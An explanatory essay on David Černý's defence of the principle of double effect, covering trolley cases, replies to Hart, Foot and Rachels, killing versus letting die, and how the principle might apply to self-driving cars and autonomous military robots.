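# David Černý on double effect and harm caused by autonomous machines

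## What is the principle of double effect, and who is David Černý?

The principle of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy for acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Under this rule, a person may cause a harm that would be wrong to intend, as long as they only foresee the harm and some further conditions hold. The usual examples come from medicine and war. A doctor may give a dying patient opioids to relieve pain, even if the dose could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain. Philosophers disagree about how to word the principle, and many think it is false.

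David Černý is a Czech moral philosopher who has defended the principle of double effect in two monographs. Since about 2018 he has also worked on the ethics of robots and self-driving vehicles. The two interests might overlap when a vehicle can no longer avoid a collision but can still swerve towards one person and away from another. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do, but it is hard to see how a principle about intentions could help, since a vehicle may not have any.

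### Černý's career

Černý studied philosophy in Bologna and Rome, then took a doctorate in bioethics at a medical faculty of Charles University in Prague. His Roman degree is from the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas, according to the Institute of State and Law's page *David Černý*, and Aquinas features prominently in his later writing. His doctoral thesis, *Princip dvojího účinku* ("The Principle of Double Effect"; Černý, 2015), traced the history of the principle and then defended it. In 2016 he published a Czech monograph with the same title and the subtitle *Zabíjení v mezích morálky* ("Killing within the bounds of morality").

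Routledge published Černý's English monograph, *The Principle of Double Effect*, in 2020, though the Karel Čapek Center's page *David Černý* gives the year as 2022. It also covers the principle's history first and then defends it. Catholic theologians developed the principle, but Černý writes from a non-theological perspective and wants readers with no stake in Catholic teaching to take it seriously.

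Černý belongs to the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology, which studies ethical and legal questions in biomedicine, artificial intelligence and robotics. Three institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences and the Faculty of Science of Charles University founded the Center in October 2018. One of those institutes was the Institute of State and Law, where Černý has long worked. In April 2020 the Czech Ministry of Transport (2020) announced an ethics commission in a press release on *The operation of automated and autonomous vehicles*. Černý was named chairman, and the twelve other members came from philosophy, law, engineering and the car industry. The commission issued recommendations in May 2021, and Černý was still its chairman in the summer of 2025.

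His largest project on vehicles is *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Oxford University Press, 2022), a collection of essays he edited with Jenkins and Hříbek. It has 26 chapters, one of which he wrote.

### The four conditions

Acts with both good and bad effects are common, and most do not involve killing. Černý opens his dissertation with a father who breaks the speed limit to get his sick son to hospital, raising the risk of hitting a pedestrian. He also mentions a man who visits a friend in hospital, knowing that this will anger his wife. Prohibiting every foreseeable harm would rule out much of ordinary life, so a moral theory has to say which harms a person may knowingly cause.

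Černý (2019), in *Princip dvojího účinku a trolleyologie* ("The principle of double effect and trolleyology"), considers an act φ with a good effect D1 and a bad effect D2. A person may perform φ if four conditions hold:

1. φ is morally good, or at least indifferent.
2. D2 is not a means to D1.
3. D2 is not an object of the person's intention. The person only foresees it.
4. There is a proportionate and sufficiently serious reason to perform φ.

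The first condition concerns the act apart from the effects under discussion. Černý illustrates it with a case from criminal law. A man puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance money for some cargo. He knows that the pilot will die, but he has no interest in the pilot's death and would collect the money even if the pilot survived. Černý thinks that Aquinas would accept the man's claim not to have intended the death but would still condemn him, because he destroyed other people's property and committed fraud, and an innocent person died as a result. The principle therefore does not excuse everyone who can truthfully say "I didn't mean to".

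The second and third conditions overlap. In his dissertation, Černý explains that a harm counts as a means, in the relevant sense, only if the person intends it as a means. Anyone who uses a harm as a means therefore breaks both conditions. A person who wants a harm for its own sake, however, can break the third without breaking the second. Černý considers merging some of the conditions but keeps all four for teaching purposes. He also distinguishes two kinds of intention, one concerning what a person is doing and the other concerning why.

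Černý's wording of the fourth condition varies. In the 2019 article he asks for a serious and proportionate reason, while in the version he settles on in the dissertation, the good effect must outweigh the bad. The second wording is more demanding and brings a comparison of outcomes into the principle. Consequences therefore matter to Černý, but however good they are overall, they cannot justify an act that fails one of the other conditions.

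### Aquinas on killing in self-defence

Černý traces this reasoning to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. He says that one act can have two effects, one that the agent intends and another that is outside the intention (*praeter intentionem*), and that the act takes its moral character from what the agent intends. Self-defence may both save the defender and kill the attacker. A defender who intends only to survive does nothing wrong, provided the force is proportionate to that end. Someone who uses more violence than the defence requires acts wrongly, even with a good intention.

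Aquinas's notion of proportion differs somewhat from the modern fourth condition. As Černý reads him, Aquinas requires a defender with several ways of staying alive to choose the least harmful, which is a test of necessity. The modern condition requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the bad one, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose five people attack one person, who can survive only by killing them all. The force is necessary for survival, but a simple count of lives goes against the defender. Anyone who applies the weighing test to self-defence has to explain why the count should not be so simple, perhaps because the attackers are to blame for the danger.

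Aquinas also makes an exception, absent from Černý's list, for soldiers and officers of the law. They may intend to kill in defending themselves because they act with public authority and for the common good, but they do wrong if private hatred moves them.

Historians dispute whether this passage contains the principle, and some date it to the later Spanish theologians of the school of Salamanca. Černý sides with those who trace it to Aquinas. In the summary of his dissertation, *Princip dvojího účinku* (2015), he credits the first modern formulation to Jean-Pierre Gury, a nineteenth-century French Jesuit. He argues that the versions between Aquinas and the present differ in substance, play different roles in different moral theories and sometimes lead to different answers to the same dilemma. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to Černý's.

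### Opioids and the munitions depot

Černý gives two examples of the principle at work. The first is whether a doctor may give opioids to a patient at the end of life. These drugs relieve severe pain, but they can also weaken the patient's drive to breathe and so hasten death.

Černý applies the four conditions in order. Giving approved drugs for their approved purpose is at least morally indifferent. The relief comes from the drugs, not from the patient's death, so the bad effect is not a means to the good one. A doctor who adjusts the dose correctly intends to relieve pain, not to cause death, even if medical training lets the doctor foresee it. If the pain is intense and chronic, relief outweighs the risk. All four conditions then hold, so the doctor may give the drugs.

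Two cases in Černý's dissertation help answer the worry that the third step may be too easy, since a doctor who wanted a patient dead could simply say he aimed to relieve pain. In one, a doctor learns that a dying patient has made him his heir. Afraid that visiting relatives will change the patient's mind, he injects a lethal mixture and leaves the room. When he returns, the patient is still breathing, so he injects a larger dose. In the other, a doctor gives a cancer patient a very high dose of a painkiller, after warning him that it may greatly shorten his life and getting his consent. This doctor returns to find the patient asleep and free of pain, and has nothing left to do. The patient's survival is good news to the second doctor, while the first sees it as a failure and tries again.

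This suggests that we can test whether someone intends a harm by asking what that person would do if the harm did not occur. We don't have to rely on the doctor's own account, because an intention guides further action, which other people can often observe. The dose is also evidence, since it is hard to believe that a doctor's aim was to relieve pain if the dose was far larger than the pain required.

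The second example comes from the ethics of war, where a strict rule forbids attacks on civilians. Černý points out that if the rule covered every civilian death, no war could be just, because hardly any modern offensive can avoid all risk to civilians. He uses double effect to correct this: intended attacks on civilians are always wrong, but under the four conditions an army may bomb a munitions depot, for example, even though it expects some civilians to die.

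Černý only sketches this case in the article, but the steps are easy to fill in. Destroying enemy munitions is a permissible kind of act only if the war is just, so otherwise the raid fails the first condition. The raid helps by depriving the enemy of ammunition, and the deaths of people living nearby contribute nothing to that. To test the commander's intention, suppose the civilians leave the area the night before. A commander who intended only to destroy the depot will be relieved and bomb it as planned, while one who intended to kill the civilians will look for them elsewhere.

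The remaining condition, proportion, is the hardest of the four to judge here. The raid might be justified if the depot supplies a major offensive, but not if it is half empty. The condition requires comparing military advantage with human lives, and the four conditions provide no common measure for the two. In the opioid case, the patient who gets the relief also bears the risk and can consent to both. The people who live beside the depot bear the risk of the raid without benefiting from it or being asked for their consent.

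### Consequentialism, deontology and two trolleys

The main opponents of the principle are consequentialists, who hold that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. They also need an account of which consequences are good. Černý notes that adding a theory of well-being to consequentialism gives a version of utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. According to deontological theories, some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Double effect belongs with these theories, particularly those that give weight to what people intend.

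Two thought experiments show where the two sides disagree. Both belong to the trolley problem, named after the American word for a tram. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced a thought experiment about a runaway tram in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the cases that are now standard.

In the **switch** case, a passer-by sees a tram with failed brakes heading for five workers on the track. If the passer-by pulls a lever within reach, the tram will turn onto a side track and kill the one worker there.

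In the **footbridge** case, a tourist stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. A runaway tram is again approaching five workers. The tourist can stop it only by pushing the man off the bridge so that his body blocks the tram.

Each case offers a choice between one death and five. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own results, should on these facts recommend both pulling the lever and pushing the man. Most people feel able to pull the lever, about 77 percent according to a figure Černý cites from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. But pushing the man seems plainly wrong to Foot, Thomson and Černý.

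The two cases differ under double effect. Pulling a lever is morally indifferent in itself. The passer-by intends to save five people, and the death of the worker on the side track does nothing to save them, since the rescue would still succeed if he jumped clear. Saving five lives is a proportionate reason for accepting one death. On the bridge, the tourist needs the man's body to stop the tram. If the man stepped back from the railing, the plan would fail, and the tourist would have to grab him and try again. The tourist therefore uses the man as a means, and the number of people saved no longer matters.

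Whether pulling the lever is permissible depends on who pulls it and why. Černý imagines a tram driver who has long wanted a certain man dead. The brakes fail, the driver recognises that man as the lone worker on the other track, and he steers towards him without hesitation. Five people live and one dies, as before. The death is still not a means of saving the five, but the driver now intends it, so the third condition fails. Many people will find this result strange, since the driver did what was needed to save the five workers.

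In an interview for the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Autonomous vehicles* (2022), Černý says that the tram case lets researchers explore people's intuitions about harm distribution, which means deciding who bears a harm that can no longer be fully avoided. He does not think these intuitions prove the principle, but in his dissertation he calls them a solid starting point for further argument. There he argues that if intentions matter to the moral assessment of acts, which consequentialists deny, then the principle is a reasonable way to justify some acts that cause harm.

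## How does Černý defend the principle against its critics?

Černý's defence depends on a moral distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. In his 2019 article he answers two critics. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the distinction made no moral difference in the cases where Catholic moralists had relied on it. Philippa Foot thought she could explain the same moral judgements in another way.

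### Hart's objection and the two dentists

Hart came to the question through criminal law. In the 1868 case *R v Desmond*, Irish republicans had tried to free two comrades by blowing up a prison wall, and the explosion killed several people who lived nearby. The bombers had not aimed at those deaths, but in law it was enough that they could have foreseen them. Hart pointed out that this legal usage differs from ordinary speech, in which people kill intentionally only if the death is their end or their means.

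Hart's criticism of double effect concerns two operations on pregnant women. In a hysterectomy, a surgeon removes a cancerous uterus to save the woman's life, and the fetus inside it dies. In a craniotomy, the woman will die in a difficult birth unless the surgeon crushes the skull of the fetus and takes it out. Catholic moralists allowed the first operation and forbade the second because they thought that only the second surgeon intends a death. Hart replied that neither does, because the second surgeon needs to get the fetus out of the woman's body, and its death does not help with that. The two operations have different causal structures, which our language reflects, but Hart saw no corresponding moral difference.

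Černý answers that crushing the skull is plainly a means, since that is how the surgeon gets the fetus out. He then uses the example of two dentists to argue that intended and foreseen harm differ morally. Both drill a decayed tooth knowing that it will hurt, but one is a sadist who also wants to cause pain. The ordinary dentist will work gently to keep the pain as low as he can, while the sadist will act on his wish to cause it. Černý concludes that the difference between the two dentists is more than verbal.

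A well-known objection to arguments of this kind is that a bad person can do a permissible thing. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds this view, as Delaney (2007) explains in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, a review of T. A. Cavanaugh's book of the same name. A pilot who enjoys killing civilians may still fly a justified raid on a military target. Likewise, the sadistic dentist may fill the tooth, because his pleasure reflects badly on his character but doesn't make the filling impermissible.

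Delaney thinks this is too quick, because enjoying a harm is different from intending it. A pilot who intends civilian deaths will probably turn back if the civilians escape the blast. This distinction helps Černý, whose sadist also intends the pain. But it helps most when the intention changes what the dentist does, for example if he drills longer than necessary. If the two dentists drill in the same way, Thomson's objection is much harder to answer. Even if the dentist example shows that intentions matter, it doesn't show that the surgeon in the craniotomy intends a death.

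### The trapped caver

Foot replied to Hart with a story about cavers. A party lets a fat man lead the way out of a cave, and he gets stuck in the exit. Water is rising behind him, and the others will drown unless they use their dynamite to clear the way. If they used it, they might then say that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Foot found this claim absurd, and Černý agrees.

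The story illustrates the closeness problem. Some harms are so closely connected to what a person intends that we cannot seriously call them side effects, but it is difficult to say how close the connection must be. Without an answer, almost anyone can escape the principle by describing their aim narrowly enough. In the summary of his dissertation, Černý calls this the greatest challenge for defenders of double effect.

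### What someone is doing, and why

Černý approaches the problem by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A *characterising*, or proximate, intention is what someone means to do, and a *final*, or remote, intention is why they do it. A thirsty man who drinks a glass of water has the characterising intention of drinking it and the final intention of quenching his thirst.

Černý's dissertation shows why we need intentions even to describe an act. Two people each drink a glass of poison and die. One thinks it is water and the other wants to die. Their movements and the results are the same, but the first makes a tragic mistake and the second commits suicide.

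Černý also uses the distinction to answer the American philosopher James Rachels, who denied that intentions affect whether an act is right. Rachels imagined two people who visit their grandmother in hospital and cheer her up. One loves her and the other hopes to inherit. Rachels thought they did the same thing, so if one acted rightly, both did, and only their characters differ. Černý replies that they share a characterising intention but not a final one. One visit is an expression of love and the other an attempt at manipulation, and he takes these to be facts about the visits as well as the visitors.

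Rachels could accept both descriptions and still ask why the second visit is wrong. In *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik (2022) lists a similar question among the challenges to double effect, namely why the permissibility of an act should depend on the agent's state of mind. He separates this from the more basic challenge of explaining why the difference between intended and incidental harm ever matters morally. He answers the basic challenge by saying that intentional harm expresses a desire to harm the victim, which violates a standard of solidarity between human beings. Černý claims less than Stuchlik, because he defends double effect for people who already accept that intentions matter in ethics.

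In the dissertation, Černý applies the two intentions to the closeness problem, using the craniotomy as an example. The surgeon's characterising intention is to crush the skull, and crushing the skull *is* killing the fetus, so the death is not a further consequence. The operation therefore fails the first condition, on the nature of the act, before side effects are considered. Removing a uterus is a different act, and the death of the fetus is a consequence of it.

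Černý supports this with the example of a thief who takes his neighbour's watch. The thief may never think of the word "theft", but he intends to take someone else's property without permission, and that is theft. Černý follows the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who criticised the idea that we can choose our intentions by choosing what to tell ourselves.

This is a good answer to people who merely relabel what they are doing, but it is less clear that it answers Hart. In the 2019 article, Černý states the cavers' excuse in terms of the same two intentions: they are blasting the exit open, and they are doing it to survive, so they only foresee the death. He rejects the excuse because blowing a man to pieces is, as he puts it, intrinsically connected with killing him. That reason doesn't come from the two intentions, and it raises the closeness problem again.

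Delaney raises a similar complaint against Cavanaugh, who tried to solve the problem with a theory of intention that Černý also uses. Cavanaugh argued that the aim of crushing the skull guides the surgeon in a craniotomy, while the death of the fetus does not guide the surgeon in a hysterectomy. Delaney points out that Hart would say the first surgeon is guided by the aim of changing the shape of the head, not by a death. He calls Cavanaugh's argument "wholly question begging".

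The review is older than Černý's dissertation, but its objection also applies to the dissertation. Hart can agree that crushing the skull kills the fetus and still deny that the surgeon intends it *as* a killing. The example of the thief doesn't answer this, because taking someone's property in that way is theft by definition, whereas crushing a skull kills because of how bodies work. Černý says only that it is hard to imagine a human being surviving it in present circumstances. But a fetus too young to live outside the womb also dies when a surgeon removes the uterus, so Černý still has to explain why the first death is part of the act and the second is a consequence of it.

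So the distinction seems to restate the closeness problem rather than solve it. Černý has a better reply elsewhere in the article. Even if the surgeon intends only to crush the skull, he still intends to maim the fetus, with fatal results, and Černý thinks this is impermissible too. Likewise, cavers who intend to blow a man to pieces already intend something terrible, so we need not settle whether they also intend his death. This reply requires a wider prohibition, which has to cover grave injuries as well as deaths and make an exception for surgeons who amputate a limb for the patient's own good.

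Warren Quinn, whose view Delaney also describes, responds differently. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to benefit from their involvement. The cavers do this to the trapped man whatever they think about his death. But Cavanaugh objects that Quinn's version cannot distinguish euthanasia from sedating a dying patient, and that it is more about the victim's right not to be used than about anyone's intentions.

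### Would the driver be relieved?

Černý has a more practical way to find out what someone intends. We can ask how the person would react if the harm did not happen, as with the doctor who returns to find his patient still breathing. An ordinary tram driver who turns towards one worker to spare five will be greatly relieved if that worker jumps clear. The murderous driver wanted the worker dead, so he will not be relieved and will make another plan to kill him, perhaps with poison.

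The test makes sense given the theory of intention that Černý and Cavanaugh take from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. According to Bratman, an intention commits us to acting, leads us to look for ways to carry it out and rules out plans that conflict with it. The murderous driver therefore keeps looking for ways to kill after the first attempt fails, which the ordinary driver has no reason to do.

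The word "relief" can mislead. Černý notes that a surgeon who kills one patient for his organs may take no pleasure in it and would be glad of another way to save the other patients. But without another way, he has to kill the patient, and if the first injection is too weak, he must give a second. It is therefore better to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the victim came to no harm.

This test gives Černý the wrong answer about the cavers. If the explosion cleared the exit and the trapped man somehow survived, his friends would be overjoyed and their plan would have worked, so according to the test they never intended his death. The same is true of the surgeon, whose plan would also have worked if the fetus could survive a craniotomy. The test identifies murderers well, but when the harm is very close to the aim, it supports Hart, and Černý needs another reason to reject its answer.

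### Foot's negative and positive duties

Foot took double effect more seriously than Hart did. She thought that it explained some firm moral judgements, and that anyone who gives it up must explain them another way. She also argued for it with the case of a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. Double effect lets us refuse, and without a principle like it, we would be at the mercy of anyone prepared to make such threats.

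But Foot believed she had found a better explanation. She distinguishes negative duties, which forbid acts such as killing or stealing, from positive duties, which require acts such as caring for one's children. She counts helping strangers among the positive duties, even when it is not strictly a duty. As Černý reads her, negative duties always take priority over positive ones, and the number of lives at stake matters only when duties of the same kind conflict.

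She applies this to four cases, which Černý retells with small changes:

- **Judge.** A child has been murdered and riots are spreading. A judge can stop them, and save five lives, by having a man he knows to be innocent convicted and executed.
- **Tram driver.** The driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workers, or turn and kill one.
- **Scarce drug.** A doctor has a single dose of a drug. One patient needs all of it, while five others need only a fifth each.
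- **Transplant.** Five patients need organs. A doctor can save them by killing a healthy young man who has come in with a minor wound.

Most people think the driver may turn and the doctor may give the drug to the five, but the judge and the transplant doctor may not kill. A utilitarian who counts only lives would save the five in all four cases. Foot and the defenders of double effect both avoid that conclusion, for different reasons.

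| Case | Foot's explanation | Double effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The negative duty not to kill one beats the positive duty to save five | Forbidden: the death is the means of calming the town |
| Tram driver | Two negative duties conflict, so the driver should kill fewer | Permitted: the driver only foresees the death |
| Scarce drug | Two positive duties conflict, so the doctor should save more | Permitted: the doctor would welcome a second dose |
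| Transplant | The negative duty not to kill one beats the positive duty to save five | Forbidden: the doctor must kill to get the organs |

Černý grants that Foot's duties explain all four cases very well. But her account of the tram depends on a driver who will kill five people if he stays on course. A passer-by at the switch kills nobody by walking away, so a negative duty now conflicts with a positive one, and Foot's rule forbids pulling the lever. Most people think pulling it is permissible. Černý credits Thomson with showing that Foot's solution fails here, and he counts it in favour of double effect that the principle does not fail in the same case.

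Foot may be able to avoid this problem. In a 1985 paper that Černý mentions in a footnote, she distinguishes starting a harmful sequence of events from diverting one already under way. A passer-by who pulls the lever only diverts the tram.

### The poison gas and the climbers

Foot offers a case that can help us choose between the two explanations because they lead to different conclusions about it. Doctors can save five patients only by making a substance that gives off poisonous gas. The gas will leak into the next room and kill a patient they cannot move. Foot's rule forbids this because saving the five would involve killing one. Double effect seems to permit it, since the patient's death is neither the doctors' aim nor their means.

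Foot thinks that this case favours her view, and adds that the dead patient's relatives could probably sue the hospital successfully. Černý objects that she has moved from morality to law. A verdict would not settle what the doctors ought to have done, and it is hard to predict without careful legal analysis. Foot also mentions our horror at using people, for instance in medical research, but Černý points out that nobody is using the patient next door. He concedes that intuitions about the gas will differ, so the case doesn't settle the dispute.

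Černý offers another case. Five climbers and their equipment hang from a single rope, and the last piton holding it is about to give way. Directly below the equipment, another climber is asleep. If the five cut the equipment loose, it will fall on the sleeper and kill him. If they do nothing, all five will fall to their deaths but miss him. They cut it loose. Černý expects most of us to feel that they were right to do so. Foot's view implies that they were wrong, because they broke a negative duty in order to save lives. Her later distinction does not avoid this conclusion, because the equipment was not falling until they cut it loose.

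The argument rests on an intuition, and Černý gives no evidence that others share it. There is also some reason to doubt the intuition. Because the five are about to die, we may feel unable to blame them, which is not the same as thinking that they acted permissibly. Černý sees part of this problem, and in a footnote he adds a seventh climber, safe on his own rope, whom the others beg to cut the equipment loose. That removes self-defence, but it also makes the case much more like the poison gas case, with a safe outsider killing someone who was in no danger, and this may weaken the original intuition.

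Černý himself says the two cases are analogous. If so, those who condemn the doctors can reason in the opposite direction and condemn the climbers too. Double effect seems to permit both, so it doesn't support those who condemn the doctors but excuse the climbers. They might instead appeal to the emergency, or to the risks that climbers accept when they sleep under a rock face.

Černý's application of the principle also has a gap. In both cases he checks the act, the aim, the intention and the means, but he never separately asks whether there is a proportionate reason for the harm. Perhaps five lives against one is reason enough, but a defender of double effect who disliked the result in the gas case could object on this point. Černý concludes only that the climbers tend to favour double effect.

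### Doing and allowing harm

Černý opposes Foot's attempt to replace double effect. He is not attacking the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which Foot's duties follow closely. If he is right about the climbers, the duty not to kill does not always override the duty to save, but it could still weigh more. In his writing on euthanasia, he argues that killing is morally different from letting die.

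In the two-part article *Aktivní a pasivní eutanazie* ("Active and passive euthanasia"), Černý (2016) first considers how to tell active from passive euthanasia. Whether a person moves is a poor guide. A surgeon who wants his patient dead can kill him by standing still and letting him bleed. A man who phones his accountant to cancel a cheque for a starving village has acted, but he has let the villagers die rather than killed them. Černý therefore looks at the chain of events that ends in death, which he calls a *fatal sequence*. Roughly, a person who starts or sustains the sequence kills, and a person who does neither lets die. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill onto a stranger kills him, while someone who could park a car in the boulder's path but drives on lets him die.

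The difficult case is a doctor who switches off a ventilator, because this removes a barrier that was holding back the sequence leading to the patient's death. Černý counts this as letting die if three conditions are met: the doctor or a colleague put the barrier there, it depends on their continued support, and good medical practice gives them reason to remove it. A doctor who switches off a recovering patient's ventilator in order to inherit fails the third condition and therefore kills the patient.

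That is surely the right verdict, but the third requirement creates a problem. Earlier in the article, Černý rejects drawing the line by asking who is morally or legally responsible for the death, because moral judgement presupposes the distinction and so cannot be the basis for it. Yet his own definition now requires good reasons for removing the barrier. He can say that these are professional standards rather than moral verdicts, but the standards presumably rest on moral views about when to end treatment.

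In the second part, Černý (2016) asks whether the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. Rachels had argued that it does not, using two cases about a man who will inherit from his young nephew. In one, the man drowns the boy in the bath. In the other, he comes to drown him, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The two acts seem equally bad and differ only in that one is a killing, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Černý replies that the inference fails if several factors matter at once. The man's murderous motive may be so bad that it hides a real difference, which would be apparent in other cases.

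The New Zealand philosopher Graham Oddie has a more formal argument. Let Kₙ be the value of killing n people and Lₙ the value of letting n people die, both negative. Oddie assumes that killing n people is no worse than letting n + 1 die, that letting one person die is no worse than killing one, and that each further death adds the same amount. It follows that

L₁ ≥ K₁ ≥ ((n + 1)/n) × L₁.

Oddie argues that K₁ must equal L₁ because (n + 1)/n approaches 1 as n grows. Černý replies that we can add up the badness of deaths but not the wrongness of acts. Someone who justifiably kills two attackers in self-defence has not done twice the wrong of killing one, because neither killing was wrong. Oddie has therefore shown only that one death is as bad as another. Oddie's first assumption is also doubtful, because he supports it with a runaway railway carriage case in which the passenger the bystander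 kills would have died anyway.

Černý's positive argument starts from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Michael Tooley. A machine holds two children. If we press a button, the first dies and the second goes free. If we do nothing, the second dies and the first goes free. Tooley thinks we might as well toss a coin. Černý supposes that the child who will die if we do nothing has a very slightly better life, worth 101 units of pleasure against 100. He argues that if killing and letting die are equivalent, we must press the button and kill the other child for the sake of one unit, which he finds repugnant.

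Most readers will agree, but the conclusion needs the further premise that we must always bring about the best result. Someone could hold that killing and letting die are morally equivalent and still deny that so small a difference obliges anyone to act. Černý admits that his considerations do not conclusively prove the asymmetry, but he thinks they show how much we would have to accept if we gave it up.

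Černý does not treat the asymmetry as settling the debate about euthanasia either. In 2018 he published two articles in the same issue of a Czech medical journal. *Lidský život jako dobro* ("Human life as a good") argues that euthanasia is morally unacceptable, and *Eutanazie a dobrý život* ("Euthanasia and the good life") argues that it is sometimes moral.

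## Can a principle about intentions govern a machine?

The dentists, cavers and tram drivers in Černý's examples all have intentions. A self-driving car may have none, but Černý thinks we can still judge its conduct ethically. *Etika pro budoucnost* ("Ethics for the future"; Černoch and Matušková, 2018), a magazine article that quotes him, describes a case in which an elderly woman steps into the road in front of such a car while a small child runs towards her from the other side. The car will hit both of them if it only brakes, and one of them if it swerves either way.

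A human driver would probably swerve by instinct away from whichever pedestrian he noticed first, kill the other, and reproach himself for the rest of his life, although he was not to blame. Instinct and emotion play no part in the car's behaviour, so a rational choice is possible. The journalists conclude that the human reacts while the car decides, and Černý comments that this is why the car's conduct can be assessed ethically.

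The article also describes a 2017 documentary in which the presenter Michael Stevens led seven people to believe they could divert a real train away from a group of workers. Only two diverted it, although about 90 percent of people say in questionnaires that they would. Seven people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the contrast between reacting and deciding. People answering a questionnaire have time to think, as do people writing software for cars.

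The argument has a gap, because a thermostat doesn't panic either, yet it makes no decisions. The considered choice may belong to the people who decided months earlier what the car would do. If so, Černý can still say that the car's conduct can be assessed, but we would be assessing a rule that people chose.

### The swerving car and the runaway van

Černoch and Matušková set out the four conditions of double effect and then give another example involving a car. Two pedestrians have stepped into its lane, and a third is coming from the other side. The journalists write that people will agree that the car should change direction and hit only one person. They don't attribute this verdict to Černý or apply the four conditions to the example, but it is easy to do so.

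Steering is morally indifferent in itself, like pulling a lever. The two pedestrians survive because the car leaves their lane, and the death of the third contributes nothing to that. The journalists' version of the fourth condition requires the good effect to outweigh the bad, and two lives presumably outweigh one, though by a smaller margin than five would. The remaining condition is that the death is not intended, but it isn't clear whose intention is relevant.

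The condition on means is easier to apply to a machine. Suppose a driverless van loses its brakes on a narrow street, with five people on a crossing at the bottom. It can't leave the street, but a heavy man is standing against a wall, and if the van hits him, his body will stop it. Software that only counts deaths will treat hitting him like the swerve, as a way to lose fewer lives. Under double effect, the van may not hit him, because his body would be the means of saving the five, as in the footbridge case.

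The relief test is whether the plan would still succeed without the harm. Strictly applied, it doesn't separate the two cases as it should. If the man at the wall were somehow unhurt by the impact, the van would still have stopped, because the plan depends on his body and not on his injuries.

A better test is to imagine that the victim is absent. The swerve still saves two people without the third pedestrian, but the van runs on into the crossing without the man at the wall. A computer could make this comparison by running its prediction twice, once with the person and once without. But the test detects whether a plan uses someone, which is closer to Warren Quinn's version of double effect than to Černý's. It would also excuse the cavers, since they would have preferred to find the exit empty.

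### Whose intention counts?

One possible answer is that nobody's intention counts. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a study of the law and ethics of self-driving cars from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, attributes the outcomes of such crashes to algorithms rather than human intention, but maintains that those outcomes matter morally. This answer would make the principle far too permissive, because every harm a machine causes would be unintended, including the death of the man at the wall.

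Under Černý's definition, a machine can be an agent without having intentions. In his 2019 article, he treats an intention as a mental state that guides what someone does. In his 2023 *Etika letálních autonomních vojenských robotů* ("The ethics of lethal autonomous military robots"), he calls any system an agent if it perceives its surroundings through sensors and interacts with the world through actuators, the parts that move it or let it move other things. An *agent function* maps what the system perceives to actions, and an *agent program* implements that function. The function can be as simple as "if there is an obstacle in front of you, turn right".

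The relief test doesn't help with an agent this simple. The agent turns right at every obstacle whether or not the turn achieves anything, so we can't infer an aim from its later behaviour. But Černý requires a military robot to also make plans, carry out a selected action and pursue military goals. Such a robot might check whether its target is still moving and fire again if it is, like the doctor who returned with a larger dose. On Bratman's theory, this kind of persistence is typical of someone who intends a result.

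We might therefore say that the robot intends to disable its target, in a sense sufficient for double effect, without claiming that it has a mind. In the same sense, the swerving car doesn't intend to hit the third pedestrian, because its plan doesn't include a second attempt if she jumps clear. Černý doesn't make this argument in the paper, and his description of intentions as mental states counts against it.

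Programmers have intentions. Suppose one writes an instruction to steer towards the smaller group when a collision is unavoidable. In Černý's terms, her characterising intention is to write that rule and her final intention is to save lives. She will be relieved to hear that a pedestrian jumped clear. A colleague might write the same instruction because he hates cyclists, who often ride alone, and hopes the cars will kill some of them, in which case he will be disappointed when one escapes.

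Their cars behave identically. The colleague acts wrongly by the standard Černý applies to the murderous tram driver, but it would be odd to recall his cars and leave hers on the road. Thomson's objection is stronger here than it was for the dentists, because the colleague's hatred has no further influence once the code is finished.

There may also be no such instruction. The Czech Ministry of Transport's *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021), by the commission Černý chaired, distinguishes software that follows prescribed rules from adaptive neural networks. A network can cover many more situations, but nobody has set its decisions precisely in advance. Its developers may have trained it to avoid collisions in general without forming any intention about a choice between two pedestrians and one.

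The people who approve a car for the road can study what its software does in many simulated crashes before they allow it to drive. If they approve a policy of steering towards fewer people, they foresee that it may kill someone, but they would be glad if that person escaped. If they knowingly approve a policy of hitting bystanders to slow the car, their plan includes hitting people as a means. This fits Černý's 2019 article, which describes action as carrying out a plan made up of many connected acts under one overarching intention. Designing, testing and approving a car could be parts of such a plan, though extending the idea from a person to a company is a further step.

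Even so, the approvers' good intentions are not enough. Suppose a company approves software whose only instruction in an emergency is to minimise deaths. Nobody there has thought of a man standing against a wall, so nobody intends to use him, but the software will still steer the van into him. The approvers need a duty to find out what kinds of plan the software can produce, as well as a duty not to intend harm.

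The commission's principles include something like both duties. Its principle of non-maleficence "prohibits intentional infliction of harm", while its principle of accountability assigns responsibilities to particular roles, such as developer. The company would not violate non-maleficence, but it might still violate accountability. The wording is the commission's, so we can't infer from it what role Černý himself would give each principle.

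### Double effect as software

Another approach is to make the software check its own plans. The AI researchers Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord proposed this in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They expressed the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. The system replaces the mental state with a statement about the agent's intentions, which a program can use in a proof. They tested it on simulated trolley cases.

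Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested that engineers could either build a machine around the principle of double effect from the start or add a layer that checks an existing machine's plans. The second use is more promising for cars because the underlying software could be of any type, including a neural network, as long as it gives the checking layer enough information. Their work on this was preliminary.

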